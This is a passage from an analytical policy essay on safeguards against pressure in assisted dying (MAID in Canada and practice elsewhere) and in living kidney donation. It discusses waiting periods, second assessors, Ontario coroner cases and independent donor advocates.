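Health Canada recorded 692 withdrawals among 22,535 requests for MAID in 2024, but these were not necessarily passing wishes caught by a waiting period or a repeated request. Most Canadians who ask for MAID fall under Track 1, which has no minimum wait. In 315 cases the person accepted another way of relieving their suffering, most often medication, and in 196 the person decided against MAID after learning more about it. Practitioners could give more than one reason. Some of these people would have changed their minds with or without a second request, and some may have applied again later, since the figures can include the same person more than once.

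Sixty-eight people withdrew immediately before the procedure was due, about 0.4% of those who got that far, and 16,499 went ahead. The rate may be low because almost everyone who reaches that stage is sure, or because it is hard to send a clinician away once the family has gathered, in which case the final confirmation misses some doubts. The count can't distinguish between these explanations, but 68 withdrawals are enough to show that the final confirmation is more than a formality.

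The other large group, the 4,017 people who died of another cause before receiving MAID, should not all be counted as wrongful refusals or victims of delay. In 1,661 cases the person had never chosen a date, and these people lived for a median of 45 days after asking. Health Canada suggests that some may have wanted the reassurance of being approved more than the procedure, and cites research in which approval gave seriously ill patients a sense of control. Others may not have felt ready.

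To measure how well waiting works, researchers would need to compare similar patients with and without a waiting period, and to know which of them had a passing wish or were under pressure. Canada's repeal of the ten-day wait in 2021 is hard to use for this comparison, because Parliament also opened MAID to people who were not near death and introduced waivers of final consent in the same reform. A change in withdrawals after 2021 could therefore have several causes.

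### Requests granted within a day

Without a waiting period, some people die soon after asking. The *2023 Medical Assistance in Dying (MAiD) Review Team Annual Report* from Ontario's Office of the Chief Coroner counts 54 cases in which the assessments and the procedure took place on the day of the request, and 154 in which the procedure took place the next day. The coroner's death review committee, a panel of outside experts, later reported 65 same-day deaths and the same 154 next-day deaths, according to The Catholic Herald's *Same-day assisted suicide in Canada, report reveals* (2026). The two counts may define a same-day death differently. On the higher count, 219 people died by the day after their request, just under 5% of the province's 4,644 MAiD deaths that year. Western Standard reports that all 219 were on Track 1.

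A patient who dies soon after requesting MAID has not necessarily decided in haste. She may have talked about it for months and made the formal request only when her condition suddenly worsened. Coelho (2025), a family doctor who sits on the committee and is critical of Canadian practice, is more worried about the doctors. She points out that these deaths occur most often in Western Ontario, and suspects that some providers there are inclined to approve patients quickly. The regional pattern could also arise because clinicians there are easier to reach at short notice, or because patients there ask later in their illness.

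The committee's cases include Mrs B, whose husband was worn out from caring for her, and Mr C, who was in his 70s and had metastatic cancer. According to Coelho, Mr C had expressed an interest in MAID before he became delirious and his doctors sedated him for pain. The treating team thought he no longer had capacity. A MAID practitioner withheld the sedation and tried to rouse him, and he mouthed "yes", nodded and blinked in answer to questions. The practitioner took this as proof of capacity and arranged a second assessment by video, after which Mr C received MAID.

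Even a two-day wait might have ruled out an assisted death for Mr C. If his earlier interest was a settled decision, a wait would have wrongfully refused him. If he had only been asking about his options, he may have died because there was no wait. A second request while he was still lucid would have helped to show which was true, and it could have come sooner than 15 days after the first. The ratings that Chochinov and colleagues collected changed by as much as a third of the scale within 12 hours, on average, so asking in the evening and again the next morning could be enough to detect some low points.

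### People who run out of time

Some of the 4,017 people probably lost an assisted death to delay. Assessors had found 1,502 of them eligible, but they died before the scheduled date. A further category, 752 people, died before both assessments were complete, a median of seven days after asking. Practitioners reported that 353 had asked or been referred too late, half of whom died within four days, and that 107 had lost the capacity to consent without having signed a waiver. These categories overlap, and some patients had themselves chosen the date that proved too late. Most of these people were on Track 1, which has no compulsory wait, so the cause was the time taken by assessment, scheduling and illness. A compulsory wait would have added to that time.

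The share of patients who die during a fixed wait depends on how long they have left to live. If patients die at a steady rate, a 15-day wait would see about 29% die in a group where half would die within 30 days, but only about 6% in a group where half would die within six months. The Canadian figures show a similar difference. The person died of another cause after 18% of Track 1 requests, compared with 5% of Track 2 requests, even though Track 2 has the 90-day minimum.

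This supports the common practice of requiring long waits for people who are not dying and short or waivable ones for people who are. But wishes may be least steady near the end of life. Julião and colleagues cite earlier research in which swings in the will to live grew as death approached. An exemption for imminent death therefore removes the check from people who may need it most, though they also have the most to lose from waiting. For them, repeating the question within hours, after treating whatever pain or breathlessness can be treated, seems a better compromise than a fixed two-week wait or no second request.

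### Donors who decide at once

Kidney donors rarely face such a short deadline, and their medical tests usually take longer than any waiting period for assisted dying. Yet many of them decide immediately. The psychiatrists Carl Fellner and John Marshall interviewed people who had donated in the 1960s and reported that these donors had decided on the spot. Their *Kidney Donors* (1970) describes how relatives volunteered, how families kept certain members from taking part, and how the medical team then looked for the best match. The American Medical Association's guidelines expected a reasoned and unemotional decision, but only the medical team paid any attention to them.

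Later studies complicate this a little. *Donors and Recipients of Living Kidney Donation*, a review of interview studies, reports that donors typically deliberate for a period before agreeing to compatibility tests. Quick decisions are still very common. For *Health status of living kidney donors and attitude toward donation*, Suwelack, Kröncke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,237 German donors, usually the day before surgery, and the transplant centres could not see the answers. About 84% said they had known at once that they would donate, and 38% said it had not been a decision at all.

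For 71% of these donors, the tests and preparation had lasted more than six months. Nearly half (46%) found this too long, and only three people found it too short. The wait may have been more useful to people who had second thoughts and dropped out, but the survey didn't include them, so it can't show how many there were. Donors who give to strangers are similarly firm in their decision. In *Twenty Years of Unspecified Kidney Donation*, almost all of them said they had never doubted it, although people around them regularly called them crazy.

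A quick and consistent decision can be voluntary or made under pressure. A father who immediately offers his daughter a kidney will probably offer again six months later, but a brother who knows that his parents will never forgive a refusal may be just as quick and consistent. In the German survey, 24 donors reported feeling some pressure to donate. Four of them called it moderate or stronger, and all four were donating to their own child. They had completed the whole preparation, and their centres had approved them for surgery.

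## Second assessors

The Netherlands, Canada, Oregon and the Australian states bring in a second clinician to form a separate opinion, because asking a person twice achieves little if the same doctor misreads both answers in the same way. The second assessor may notice that a husband answers every question for his wife, or may be less reluctant to disappoint a family the first doctor has known for years. How much a second opinion adds depends on how independent it is and on what happens when the second assessor finds that the decision is not voluntary.

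### What a second assessor does

A Dutch doctor who intends to perform euthanasia must first consult at least one other doctor, who sees the patient and gives a written opinion on whether the legal criteria are met, including whether the request is voluntary. Most of these consultants come from SCEN (Support and Consultation on Euthanasia in the Netherlands), a Royal Dutch Medical Association programme that trains doctors for the role. Before visiting the patient, the consultant receives the first doctor's account and the relevant medical records. SCEN normally supplies whichever consultant is on duty in the region, which makes it harder for the doctor to pick one who is known to agree. The doctor may go ahead against the consultant's advice but must justify the decision to the review committee afterwards.

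In Oregon and Canada, nobody can have an assisted death until a second assessor has agreed in writing. In Canada, this assessor may be a nurse practitioner. The Criminal Code does not specify how long the second assessment should last or which records the assessor should read. In two of the Ontario cases discussed below, the second assessment took place by video.

The Australian states call the first assessor the coordinating practitioner and the second the consulting practitioner, and both must complete approved training. In Western Australia and Queensland, an assessor who cannot tell whether the person is acting voluntarily must refer the person to someone with the skills to find out.

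### Independence from the first doctor and from the patient

A second assessor can be too close to the first doctor or to the patient. A junior doctor may hesitate to contradict the senior colleague who writes her references, and a doctor who is also a family friend may already have promised to help. The laws deal with these two problems unevenly.

| | Independence from the first assessor | Independence from the patient | If the second assessor disagrees |
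|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No family, working or hierarchical tie | No personal or treating relationship | The first doctor may go ahead but must justify it afterwards |
| Canada | Neither supervises or mentors the other, and neither knows of another tie that would affect objectivity | No known inheritance or other material benefit beyond normal pay, and no known tie that would affect objectivity | Another assessor may give the second approval |
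| Oregon | No rule | No rule | Another physician may give the second approval |
| Western Australia and Queensland | Must form an opinion independently | Not a relative or a known beneficiary | The first practitioner may refer the person for a further assessment |

Canada's definition covers both relationships, and each assessor has to meet it. Unlike the Dutch rule, it does not exclude a doctor who is already treating the patient. This has some merit, since a family doctor may know that a woman has only recently begun deferring to her husband. But the doctor may also be influenced by having heard the husband's side for twenty years. In Oregon, the consulting physician can be the first doctor's business partner.

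These rules mostly concern financial, professional and family ties. An assessor can satisfy every rule and still learn everything about the patient from the first doctor, or from the relative who briefed the first doctor.

### What disagreement can show

In 2024, Health Canada counted 1,327 requests, 5.9% of the total, in which an assessor found the person ineligible. This figure is a poor measure of how often second assessors disagree with the first. It includes refusals by the first assessor, and in 419 of these cases the assessment ended before anyone decided which track applied. It also leaves out disagreements that ended in approval, because a person whom one assessor rejects and two others approve is counted among the MAID deaths.

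Assessors sometimes disagree more about how the law applies than about the patient. In *What Ontario MAID Death Review Committee Reports Tell Us*, Lemmens (2025) describes a man with Alzheimer's disease whom three practitioners approved. The first approved him under Track 1, and a month later his family doctor approved him under Track 2. The third, who later carried out the procedure, also chose Track 1. The choice mattered because Track 2 would have required a 90-day assessment and ruled out a waiver of final consent. Lemmens is a law professor who sits on the committee and wants stricter rules. The coroner's office gives the committee only a selection of cases, so his examples cannot show how common such disagreements are.

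Even a complete count of disagreements between first and second assessors would be hard to interpret. If they almost never disagreed, first assessors could be sending on only clear cases, or second assessors could be deferring to them. Frequent disagreement could mean that second assessors are careful or that the criteria are vague. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could show several assessors the same recorded interviews, including some with actors playing patients under pressure, and see which assessors notice the pressure.

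### When both assessors miss the same thing

Suppose that each assessor fails to notice undue pressure with probability m. If their errors are independent, both fail with probability m². In practice the errors are probably related, since some pressure is hard to detect whoever is looking. Let r be the correlation between their errors, with 0 meaning that they are unrelated and 1 that the two assessors always miss the same cases. The chance that both miss the pressure is then

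m² + r·m(1 − m)

The second term is the covariance of the two errors, or the extra cases both assessors miss because of what they have in common. If each misses the pressure in 30% of pressured requests, both miss it in 9% of them when r = 0 and 19.5% when r = 0.5. Once the first assessor has missed the pressure, the second also misses it 30% of the time when r = 0 and 65% of the time when r = 0.5.

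| Each assessor misses | Both miss, r = 0 | Both miss, r = 0.5 | Both miss, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 30% | 9% | 19.5% | 30% |
| 60% | 36% | 48% | 60% |

The numbers are illustrative. Measuring m or r would require knowing which patients were under pressure, and assessors struggle to find that out.

Two assessors can make related errors when a relative stays in the room. *Physician-assisted suicide* (Hicks, 2006), a psychiatrist's critical review written during an earlier debate on a British bill, describes a Dutch man named Cees who asked for euthanasia a month after he was diagnosed with motor neurone disease. Both the doctor who was to perform it and the consultant let his wife answer their questions for him, although he could still speak intelligibly and type. When the doctor asked whether he was sure, he wept, and his wife said yes. Neither doctor asked to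 see him alone. Hicks chose her cases to show coercion, and this one is decades old. But the story was public only because a pro-euthanasia group had suggested it for a television documentary, so the group presumably saw nothing wrong with it.

Another cause is reliance on the first assessor for information. According to Lemmens, in the video assessment of Mr C, the Ontario man roused from sedation, the first practitioner relayed the second assessor's questions and the patient's answers. If the first practitioner had misread a nod, the second assessor would have had little chance of noticing. The main difficulty in that case was capacity, but a second assessor who hears the patient's answers only through the first is just as badly placed to detect pressure.

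Shared training can also lead both assessors to make the same errors. Lemmens argues that guidance from the Canadian Association of MAID Assessors and Providers, which the federal government has funded, leads assessors to read the legal criteria too broadly. Two assessors who follow the same guidance will tend to agree whether or not the guidance is right. But good training should teach both of them to recognise pressure. In the model, if shared training raised r from 0 to 0.5, it would have to cut each assessor's miss rate from 30% to about 16% just to keep the joint miss rate at 9%. That is a large improvement, though not an absurd one for assessors with no previous training in asking about pressure.

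A second assessor who thinks differently from the first will detect more cases of pressure but also refuse more people who are under none. If each assessor wrongly refuses 5% of voluntary requests and both must approve, about 9.8% of voluntary requests fail when the assessors' errors are independent and 7.4% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

### Psychiatric referrals in Oregon

Adding a specialist is one way to get a different kind of opinion, but Oregon doctors hardly ever do so. In 2025, they referred two patients for a psychiatric or psychological evaluation, while 400 people died under the act, so at most 0.5% of those who died were referred that year.

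This seems too low if the purpose is to find depression. Hicks concluded from the medical literature that doctors often overlook or dismiss depression in terminally ill patients who want to die sooner, and that some go ahead with an assisted death anyway. Depression does not by itself remove capacity, so a depressed patient can still qualify. But it can make someone give up on treatment that would probably help, and a doctor who has not recognised the depression cannot ask whether that is happening.

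More referrals would do less to detect pressure. A woman under pressure from a son who wants her house may have no mental disorder, in which case Oregon's law gives her doctors no reason to send her to a psychiatrist. Referral may still help in some cases, because a depressed patient may readily believe a relative who tells her she is a burden, and a psychiatrist may notice the family's behaviour during a long interview. In one Oregon case that Hicks describes, a psychiatrist thought relatives were pressing an 85-year-old woman with cancer and worsening dementia to ask for an assisted death. A psychologist then approved her, and she received it.

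### Searching for a willing assessor

That woman's family could look for another opinion because a refusal in Oregon does not end the process. Hicks observes that patients and families tend to seek out doctors who will agree, and that patients can keep trying even if their own doctor thinks they do not qualify.

Two approvals are a much weaker safeguard if people can keep looking for them. Suppose that each assessor independently approves a pressured request half the time. With only two assessors, both approve 25% of the time. If the family may try a third after a refusal, the chance of getting two approvals rises to 50%, and with up to four assessors it reaches 69%. A single assessor whose refusal is final would approve 50% of pressured requests, and so would stop more of them than a requirement for two approvals from up to four assessors. The same is true if each assessor independently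 approves 30% of pressured requests. The chance of two approvals is then 9% with only two assessors and 35% with up to four, compared with 30% for approval by a single assessor.

In the model, the search is random, but families do not choose assessors at random. A family that knows which doctors usually say yes may need only two visits. If all assessors miss the same cases, a longer search gains nothing, because later assessors will reach the same conclusion as the first.

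Banning such searches would also block some free requests. If each assessor wrongly refuses a tenth of the free requests they see, 81% are approved when the two assessors are fixed, and 99.6% when the patient can seek two approvals from up to four assessors. Doctors may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as objecting to assisted dying on principle or feeling unqualified to judge the disease. A dying person should not lose an assisted death because she happened to ask such a doctor first.

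The first assessor's reason for refusing matters, because a suspicion of pressure is evidence about voluntariness and a conscientious objection is not. It would make sense to let the person keep looking for another assessor in either case, but to require the next assessor to speak to anyone who suspected pressure and to record why they disagree. Western Australia and Queensland go some way towards this, because practitioners there must send the oversight board a report of each assessment, which creates a record of refusals. Passing the warning on may still not be enough, as a death in Ontario illustrates.

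### Mrs B

Mrs B was in her 80s. After coronary bypass surgery, she developed a bone infection and respiratory failure, her wound reopened, and she needed further operations. As she grew weaker, she chose palliative care and went home with a palliative team and support workers. *Woman killed by euthanasia wanted palliative care* (Schadenberg, 2026) reprints the account of her death by the Ontario coroner's death review committee. Schadenberg runs a campaign against euthanasia, and his own summary omits a detail from the committee's account, that Mrs B had reportedly told her family she wanted MAID.

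On the day she reportedly said so, her husband contacted a referral service on her behalf. A MAID practitioner came the next day. Mrs B told the practitioner she wanted to withdraw the request because of her personal and religious values, and that she would prefer a hospice or palliative ward, with sedation.

The following morning, she went to the emergency department. Staff noted that her husband had caregiver burnout, found her stable and sent her home. Her palliative care doctor requested a hospice bed because of the burnout. The hospice refused because she did not meet its end-of-life criteria, and the family was invited to apply for long-term care instead.

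The same day, her husband rang the provincial MAID coordination service and asked for an urgent assessment. A different practitioner assessed Mrs B and found her eligible. When contacted, the first practitioner questioned the urgency and the drastic change in her goals, and raised the possibility of coercion or undue influence because of the husband's exhaustion. The first practitioner asked to see her again the next day. The practitioner who was to provide MAID declined this request, saying her condition made it urgent. The coordination service found a third assessor, who approved her by video, and she died that evening.

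The committee's 16 members come from medicine, law, ethics, social work and other fields. They do not try to reach a consensus. Catholic Conscience's *MDRC 2024-4* explains that their reports indicate support for a view with words such as "few", "some", "many" and "most" rather than vote counts. In Mrs B's case, many members were concerned about possible coercion arising from her husband's burnout and the lack of a hospice bed. Several thought the timetable too short to explore her social circumstances, her other options for care and the disagreement between practitioners. According to a passage quoted in The Christian Institute's *Woman fast-tracked for euthanasia after husband’s ‘caregiver burnout’*, her husband had taken the lead in seeking MAID and was present at the assessments, and there was little documentation of Mrs B directing the process herself.

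Wakerell-Cruz reports in *'AGAINST HER WILL'* that some committee members pointed out that MAID does not require urgency, while most were troubled that there was no clear clinical reason to complete the assessments and the procedure in one day. Coelho wrote separately that hospice and palliative care teams should have returned to the case urgently. Kumar (2026) reports in *Woman euthanized against her will in Canada after her husband's request* that some members said families should never direct the urgency of MAID, and that the committee's report recommended further consultation or delay when assessors disagree.

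The committee's account does not establish that Mrs B died against her will, although headlines said so and politicians in Canada called the death murder. She may have preferred a hospice to MAID, and MAID to staying at home or moving into long-term care. The hospice's refusal would then explain why she changed her mind within a day. Or she may have given in to a husband who could no longer cope. What she told the second and third assessors about her change of mind would be the decisive evidence, but members complained that nobody had properly explored or documented it. Either way, a hospice bed might have kept her from asking for MAID again.

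The first practitioner did what a voluntariness assessment is supposed to do: he or she heard Mrs B's withdrawal, suspected undue influence and asked for one more day. The objection had little effect because Canadian law requires two approvals and does not say what should happen after an objection. A rule allowing an assessor who suspects pressure to postpone the procedure long enough to see the person again, alone, would have helped. A stricter definition of independence would not have, since there is no sign that the two who approved her had any improper connection. Postponement would sometimes prolong a dying person's suffering for a day, and a few people might lose their last chance to consent. But a hospital had found Mrs B stable that same morning, so waiting would probably have done her little harm.

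### A small group of practitioners

A family that wants a willing assessor will find one more easily if a few clinicians handle a large share of cases. In 2024, 102 of Canada's 2,266 MAID practitioners handled 38.0% of Track 1 cases and 27.2% of Track 2 cases, according to Health Canada. That is about 61 deaths each, compared with about five for each of the others.

In a 2025 article, Christopher Lyon, Trudo Lemmens and Scott Kim criticised this concentration and linked it to "policy capture", in which the people who provide a service gain too much control over its rules. Lemmens argues that the criteria leave assessors so much discretion that the personal habits of a few frequent providers can determine who dies. A patient may then hear more about further care or more about MAID depending on which clinician answers the call. Lemmens would narrow the criteria and have someone independent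 review requests.

A less troubling explanation comes from Hicks, a critic of the practice, who attributed a similar pattern to patients seeking out known supporters and to other doctors referring patients on because of ethical doubts, fear of liability or lack of experience. The numbers were much smaller then. In 2005, 39 Oregon doctors wrote 64 prescriptions, and one of them wrote eight. If most doctors would rather not take part, those who do will have many cases even if they are scrupulous. They will also have more practice than a doctor with five cases a year, and may have seen enough families to notice when something is wrong.

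Experience can also make a doctor less inquisitive. Hicks quotes an Oregon doctor who found that patients resented questions about their motives: "Pretty quickly I could take at face value what they're saying". A doctor who does this is unlikely to discover that a patient's son has been threatening them.

The Canadian figures do not show whether the busiest practitioners are more or less careful. They record who carried out the procedure, not who gave the second opinion, and do not include how often each practitioner turned people down. Fewer than five of the 102 practitioners provided MAID to more than ten people on Track 2, so the concentration is less marked in the cases that the law treats as more complex. For the second opinion, how often the same two people assess together matters most. A pair who have agreed on fifty cases may meet every legal test of independence and still be unlikely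 to disagree on the next one. Provinces could check this by publishing, without names, how often each pair works together and how often they disagree.

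## Donor advocates and the separation of teams

A kidney specialist who has treated a man on dialysis for ten years will want him to get a transplant. If the man's brother offers a kidney and the same specialist examines the brother, she has two patients, one of whom needs an organ from the other. Without meaning to pressure the brother, she may make the operation sound safer than it is or accept a half-hearted yes. The brother may also hide his doubts from her because he expects the recipient to hear about them.

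Giving the brother his own doctor deals with most of this, but the two doctors usually work for the same programme, which may lose a transplant when a donor drops out. American hospitals must therefore also provide a donor advocate.

### How the advocate became compulsory

Joseph Murray assembled a separate team to care for the donor before the first living-donor transplant in 1954, according to *The Independent Living Donor Advocate* by Hays, LaPointe Rudow and colleagues, guidance that the American Society of Transplantation endorsed and published in 2015. For the next half-century, no federal rule required other hospitals to do the same. A consensus statement in 2000 recommended an advocate whose only focus was the donor's best interest. This advocate would have had a veto over the final approval, according to a University of Pittsburgh slide presentation by Steel and Humar, also titled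 *The Independent Living Donor Advocate*.

After a liver donor died in 2002, New York State reviewed how its hospitals cared for living donors. Most of the review committee came from the state's five liver transplant centres, but it also included a donor and a recipient. That November, the federal Advisory Committee on Organ Transplantation heard that the New York committee had rejected a moratorium on living liver donation because it would lead to more deaths, and had unanimously agreed that each centre should set up a donor advocate team instead. The federal committee's *Summary Recommendations to the Secretary* proposed an independent advocate at every institution that transplants organs from living donors.

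The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal health insurance scheme Medicare, then made advocates compulsory. CMS's *Medicare Program; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2007) took effect that June and set the first conditions that transplant centres had to meet to take part in Medicare. The reform followed a donor's death rather than a proven case of coercion, which may help explain why many advocates see themselves mainly as protectors.

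The current federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 482.98 Condition of participation*, requires each programme to name an advocate or a team of advocates with no routine part in transplant work. Advocates must understand and be able to discuss how families and others can pressure a donor. They must represent and advise the donor, protect and promote the donor's interests, and respect the donor's decision while ensuring that it is informed and free from coercion. Protecting a donor's interests can conflict with respecting the donor's decision, for example when a woman under no pressure wants to donate despite a risk that her advocate thinks is too high.

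The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets national transplant policy. Its *Modifications to Informed Consent Requirements for Potential Living Donors* (2016) requires the advocate to stay out of the recipient's evaluation and the decision to transplant that person. If the hospital uses a team of advocates, one member must be the donor's main contact. The hospital also needs written procedures for training advocates and for handling any grievance they raise on a donor's behalf.

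The hospital may employ and supervise an advocate who meets all these requirements. CMS's guidance for inspectors, revised in December 2024, defines independence as working separately from the transplant team, to avoid conflicts such as pressure to increase the number of transplants.

### From first contact to discharge

*Independent Living Donor Advocate* (2025), a policy of the University of Toledo Medical Center in Ohio, requires the advocate to interview every prospective kidney donor before the evaluation begins and to meet the donor again during it. An early interview can spare a reluctant donor a series of tests, but the donor will not yet know much about the operation. Hays and colleagues therefore doubt that a single meeting is always enough, and want the advocate to follow up if the donor is still undecided after the evaluation.

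CMS wants the recipient absent from every discussion between donor and advocate. The advocate explains the donation process, the requirements of informed consent, the short-term and long-term risks, the possible costs to the donor, the likely outcome for the recipient and any alternative treatments. Inspectors ask living donors whether the advocate covered these topics. CMS also tells advocates not to discuss the recipient's needs. These needs are hard to separate from the recipient's likely outcome, which the donor must know to weigh the operation. Presumably an advocate may explain how well transplants tend to work but should not dwell on how much the recipient is suffering.

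The advocate also has to find out whether the donor is willing. Hays and colleagues recommend a structured interview in which the advocate checks whether the donor's account of their motives is consistent and asks them to explain the risks in their own words. At Toledo, the advocate must discuss family and other outside pressure with every donor and document the discussion. OPTN separately requires the interviewer in the psychosocial evaluation to look for pressure by asking about the donor's reasons for donating and relationship to the recipient. The donor then signs a statement that they are willing, free from inducement and coercion, and aware that they can decline at any time, but this adds little protection because a donor under threat can sign it too.

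The advocate's interview and the psychosocial evaluation are a much weaker check if one person conducts both, because someone who misses pressure on the donor once may well miss it again. In a national survey of 120 advocates, published in 2012, 53% of those who answered also conducted an evaluation other than the advocate's, according to Steel and Humar.

The advocate's findings go into the donor's medical record, which the hospital keeps separate from the recipient's. Donors with doubts can therefore tell the advocate without the recipient finding out. Hays and colleagues expect the donor team to see the findings, however, and want advocates to tell donors this. Someone determined to donate, whether from love or fear, has a reason not to tell the advocate about any pressure, because the advocate may recommend against the donation.

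If a donor hesitates, the advocate can suggest further assessment or a cooling-off period. CMS allows advocates to encourage donors to ask more questions, talk to their families again or postpone the decision, but not to advise them for or against donating. Talking to the family again could be harmful if the family is pressuring the donor. If the donor withdraws, the advocate must support the decision and can help decide what to tell the recipient, which may include a medical excuse.

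The team decides at a selection meeting whether to accept the donor. Toledo's advocate represents the donor's interests at that meeting. The advocate can interview donors from out of town by phone before they arrive for surgery, but it is hard to know over the phone who else is in the room. In the national survey, 56% of advocates had contact with donors after surgery. Half of those who reported how long they followed donors stopped within six months, so they might not hear about regrets that emerged later.

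In a kidney exchange, a donor may give a kidney to a stranger at another hospital so that a relative can receive one from someone else. CMS requires the hospital treating the recipient to check the donor's records beforehand for evidence that an advocate has met and worked with the donor.

### When the advocate and the surgeons disagree

The surgeons may be ready to accept a donor when the advocate thinks the donor's father has forced her into it. Hays and colleagues believe that such disagreements are rare and that discussion usually resolves them, but they want every programme to have an appeals process in case it does not. The appeal might go to an ethics committee, the director of nursing or the hospital's leadership. Most of these are less involved in the transplant than the surgeon but still part of the same hospital. At Toledo, the advocate can complain to the ethics committee.

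Centres differ in what they do when the advocate and the transplant team cannot agree. Advocates in the national survey described arrangements including a vote by the team and a final decision by either the transplant director or the advocate. At some centres, surgery does not go ahead without agreement. One answer was that there were no disagreements because the advocate abides by the transplant programme's rules, which suggests that some advocates have very little independence.

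Supporters of a veto for the donor advocate argue that a donor who is unwilling, at high risk of coercion or ignorant of the risks has not given valid consent, no matter how many team members want to proceed. Hays and colleagues support a veto only on those grounds and leave medical and psychosocial suitability to others. Opponents want the team to decide together, since other members may know more about donation or have information that the advocate lacks.

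The survey results are a good reason to keep any veto narrow. Advocates considered a donor who understood the risks, wanted to go ahead and had the medical and psychosocial team's approval, but whose health or mental well-being the advocate expected the surgery to damage. About half (50.7%) would not approve the operation, and 20.3% would. Nothing in the example suggests that the donor was under pressure, so a refusal would be a judgement about the donor's welfare. With an unlimited veto, many advocates would apparently block donors who had made a free and informed decision.

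Giving donor advocates a veto limited to concerns about consent seems better than giving them only a say in the decision. An advocate without a veto can identify coercion correctly and still be outvoted by people who want the transplant. The veto will cause some wrongful refusals, but OPTN policy requires a hospital that refuses a donor to tell them that another hospital may evaluate them by different criteria. This gives a second chance to wrongly refused donors but also to coercive families, and the next hospital may not know why the first refused.

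Advocates also need to attend the selection meeting to use a veto or correct a colleague's account of what the donor wants. In the survey, 54% of those who answered attended meetings about donors only, and 39% attended meetings where the team also discussed recipients. An advocate who has just heard that a young father will die without a transplant may find it harder to object. Hays and colleagues suggest discussing donors separately so that the advocate can leave before the team turns to recipients.

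### One person, a team or an outside service

Toledo relies mainly on one advocate, the donor social worker, who never works with transplant candidates or recipients. A donor can get to know a single advocate, who has a good chance of noticing if the donor's story changes. But if the advocate is inexperienced or too eager to please the surgeons, the donor has no one else to protect them.

The University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center has used a large team instead. *Independent donor ethical assessment* (Choudhury, Jotterand and colleagues, 2014) lists its members as physicians, surgeons, psychologists, ethicists, anthropologists, lawyers, a chaplain, a living kidney donor and a kidney recipient. A former donor may recognise family pressure that a surgeon would miss, and a lawyer may ask about a loan between brothers. The team also developed a standard assessment tool so that all donors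 would be examined equally strictly. A standard tool can miss problems its questions don't cover, but Choudhury and colleagues expected to revise theirs as circumstances changed.

A team takes more staff time than a single advocate, and a donor may be reluctant to describe a family quarrel in front of several people. Members can also assume that someone else has asked the awkward question, so OPTN's requirement for a main contact is sensible. *The independent donor advocate and the independent donor advocate team* (2014) describes the team approach as beneficial but points out that programmes must also decide who appoints the members. If the transplant director picks all of them, adding more people may do little to make the team independent.

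Some hospitals use advocates from an outside service. The Living Bank's advocates, all licensed social workers with transplant experience, work with the living donor programmes at the Texas Medical Center in Houston and by telehealth with hospitals elsewhere in the United States (*Our Telehealth ILDA Services*). An outside advocate has less reason to worry about colleagues or promotion. In the United Kingdom, the independent assessor reports to a regulator, so the hospital has even less control.

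Outside advocates may know less about a particular donor's risks and are harder to involve throughout the donor's care. Hays and colleagues think these advocates will need extra training and perhaps supervision. They also accept advocates from within the donor team, provided that the advocate has a narrow role and keeps separate notes, and that the donor knows about any second job the advocate holds. In the national survey, only 18% of advocates thought they needed to be outside the donor team to be independent.

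*Patient Advocacy in Vascularized Composite Allotransplantation*, which concerns people receiving transplants such as hands or faces, takes a stricter view. It argues that an advocate should ideally be neither an employee of the health system providing the treatment nor a relative or close friend of the patient. Such an advocate could speak frankly to both sides. The same independence seems right for a donor's advocate, as long as the advocate has enough time with the donor and can see the relevant records.

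An advocate's other duties matter as well. Hays and colleagues report that some inspectors barred anyone who cared for recipients of any organ from serving as an advocate, while others allowed a lung transplant social worker to advocate for kidney donors. *Utilizing Social Media to Identify Potential Living Donors*, a survey of American programmes, found that 39 of the 136 respondents whose programmes taught patients to look for donors on social media said the donor advocate was among the staff who did the teaching. This overlap is more troubling because an advocate who helps a patient find a donor is poorly placed to help that donor refuse, although the advocate may only be warning patients about privacy and legal problems.

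### Who pays

Most advocates are paid. Among those in the national survey who answered, 41% held a paid position with the transplant centre, 47% did the work as part of another paid job, and 6% were volunteers. Only 14.5% billed for their evaluations. Hays and colleagues prefer a professional employee to a lay volunteer, and want the advocate to have at least a secondary supervisor outside the transplant programme. Otherwise, whoever sets the advocate's pay or workload may also want more transplants.

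An outside service does not entirely solve this problem if the hospital pays for it, since the hospital can switch to a more compliant provider. The hospital could pay for each interview whether or not the donor goes ahead, which would at least avoid directly rewarding approval. Having someone outside the hospital choose and pay the advocate would be better, though it could add delay and cost, especially for small programmes.

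### What surveys of advocates found

Advocates come from different professions. In the 2012 survey, 36% were nurses, 33% social workers, 13% clergy and 4% psychologists. CMS requires evidence of training but no particular profession, and Hays and colleagues agree that skills matter more than profession. The training programme they propose would cover the law, medical ethics, donation and its risks, and could include following a donor through an evaluation. Some advocates in the survey had received little or no training.

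Training has probably improved since then. *The Independent Living Donor Advocate*, a blog post by Hays for the society, describes a series of online seminars that began in 2015 and drew more than 150 people a month, three times as many as expected. The attendance shows that advocates wanted instruction, but it does not show that they became better at recognising pressure. At Toledo, a new advocate trains with the previous advocate or the backup, who may pass on blind spots along with practical knowledge.

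The survey also asked which payments from a recipient or the recipient's family were acceptable. Payment for wages the donor lost during recovery was acceptable to 65% of respondents, and $5,000 towards expenses was acceptable to 25%. When the recipient was the donor's employer, 35% accepted paid time off for the surgery and recovery. Paid time off may make donation affordable, but an employee could also find it hard to refuse a boss who needs a kidney. Two advocates could learn the same facts from the same employee and disagree about whether the arrangement was a problem.

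*Ethical Challenges in Independent Living Donor Advocacy* (Vittone and Crowell, 2021) reports a survey of 34 advocates recruited through a National Kidney Foundation email list. The advocates ranked avoiding harm as the main principle behind their decisions and rated the duty to protect donors above the duty to advocate for them. Some described an internal conflict between the two. They considered donors' capacity to decide the most serious challenge, followed by emotional or psychological distress. The sample is small and probably over-represents advocates who are active in professional networks, but the emphasis on protection matches the larger survey. An advocate who concentrates on capacity and distress may overlook pressure on a calm, competent donor, such as a family's threat to cut him off.

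### Whether advocates make a difference

In published studies, programmes turned down between 13% and 36% of prospective living donors on psychosocial or advocacy grounds. The range is hard to interpret because these grounds include mental illness, poor understanding and lack of support as well as coercion. Advocates may not have been responsible for every refusal, and centres may also see different kinds of donors or set different thresholds for refusal.

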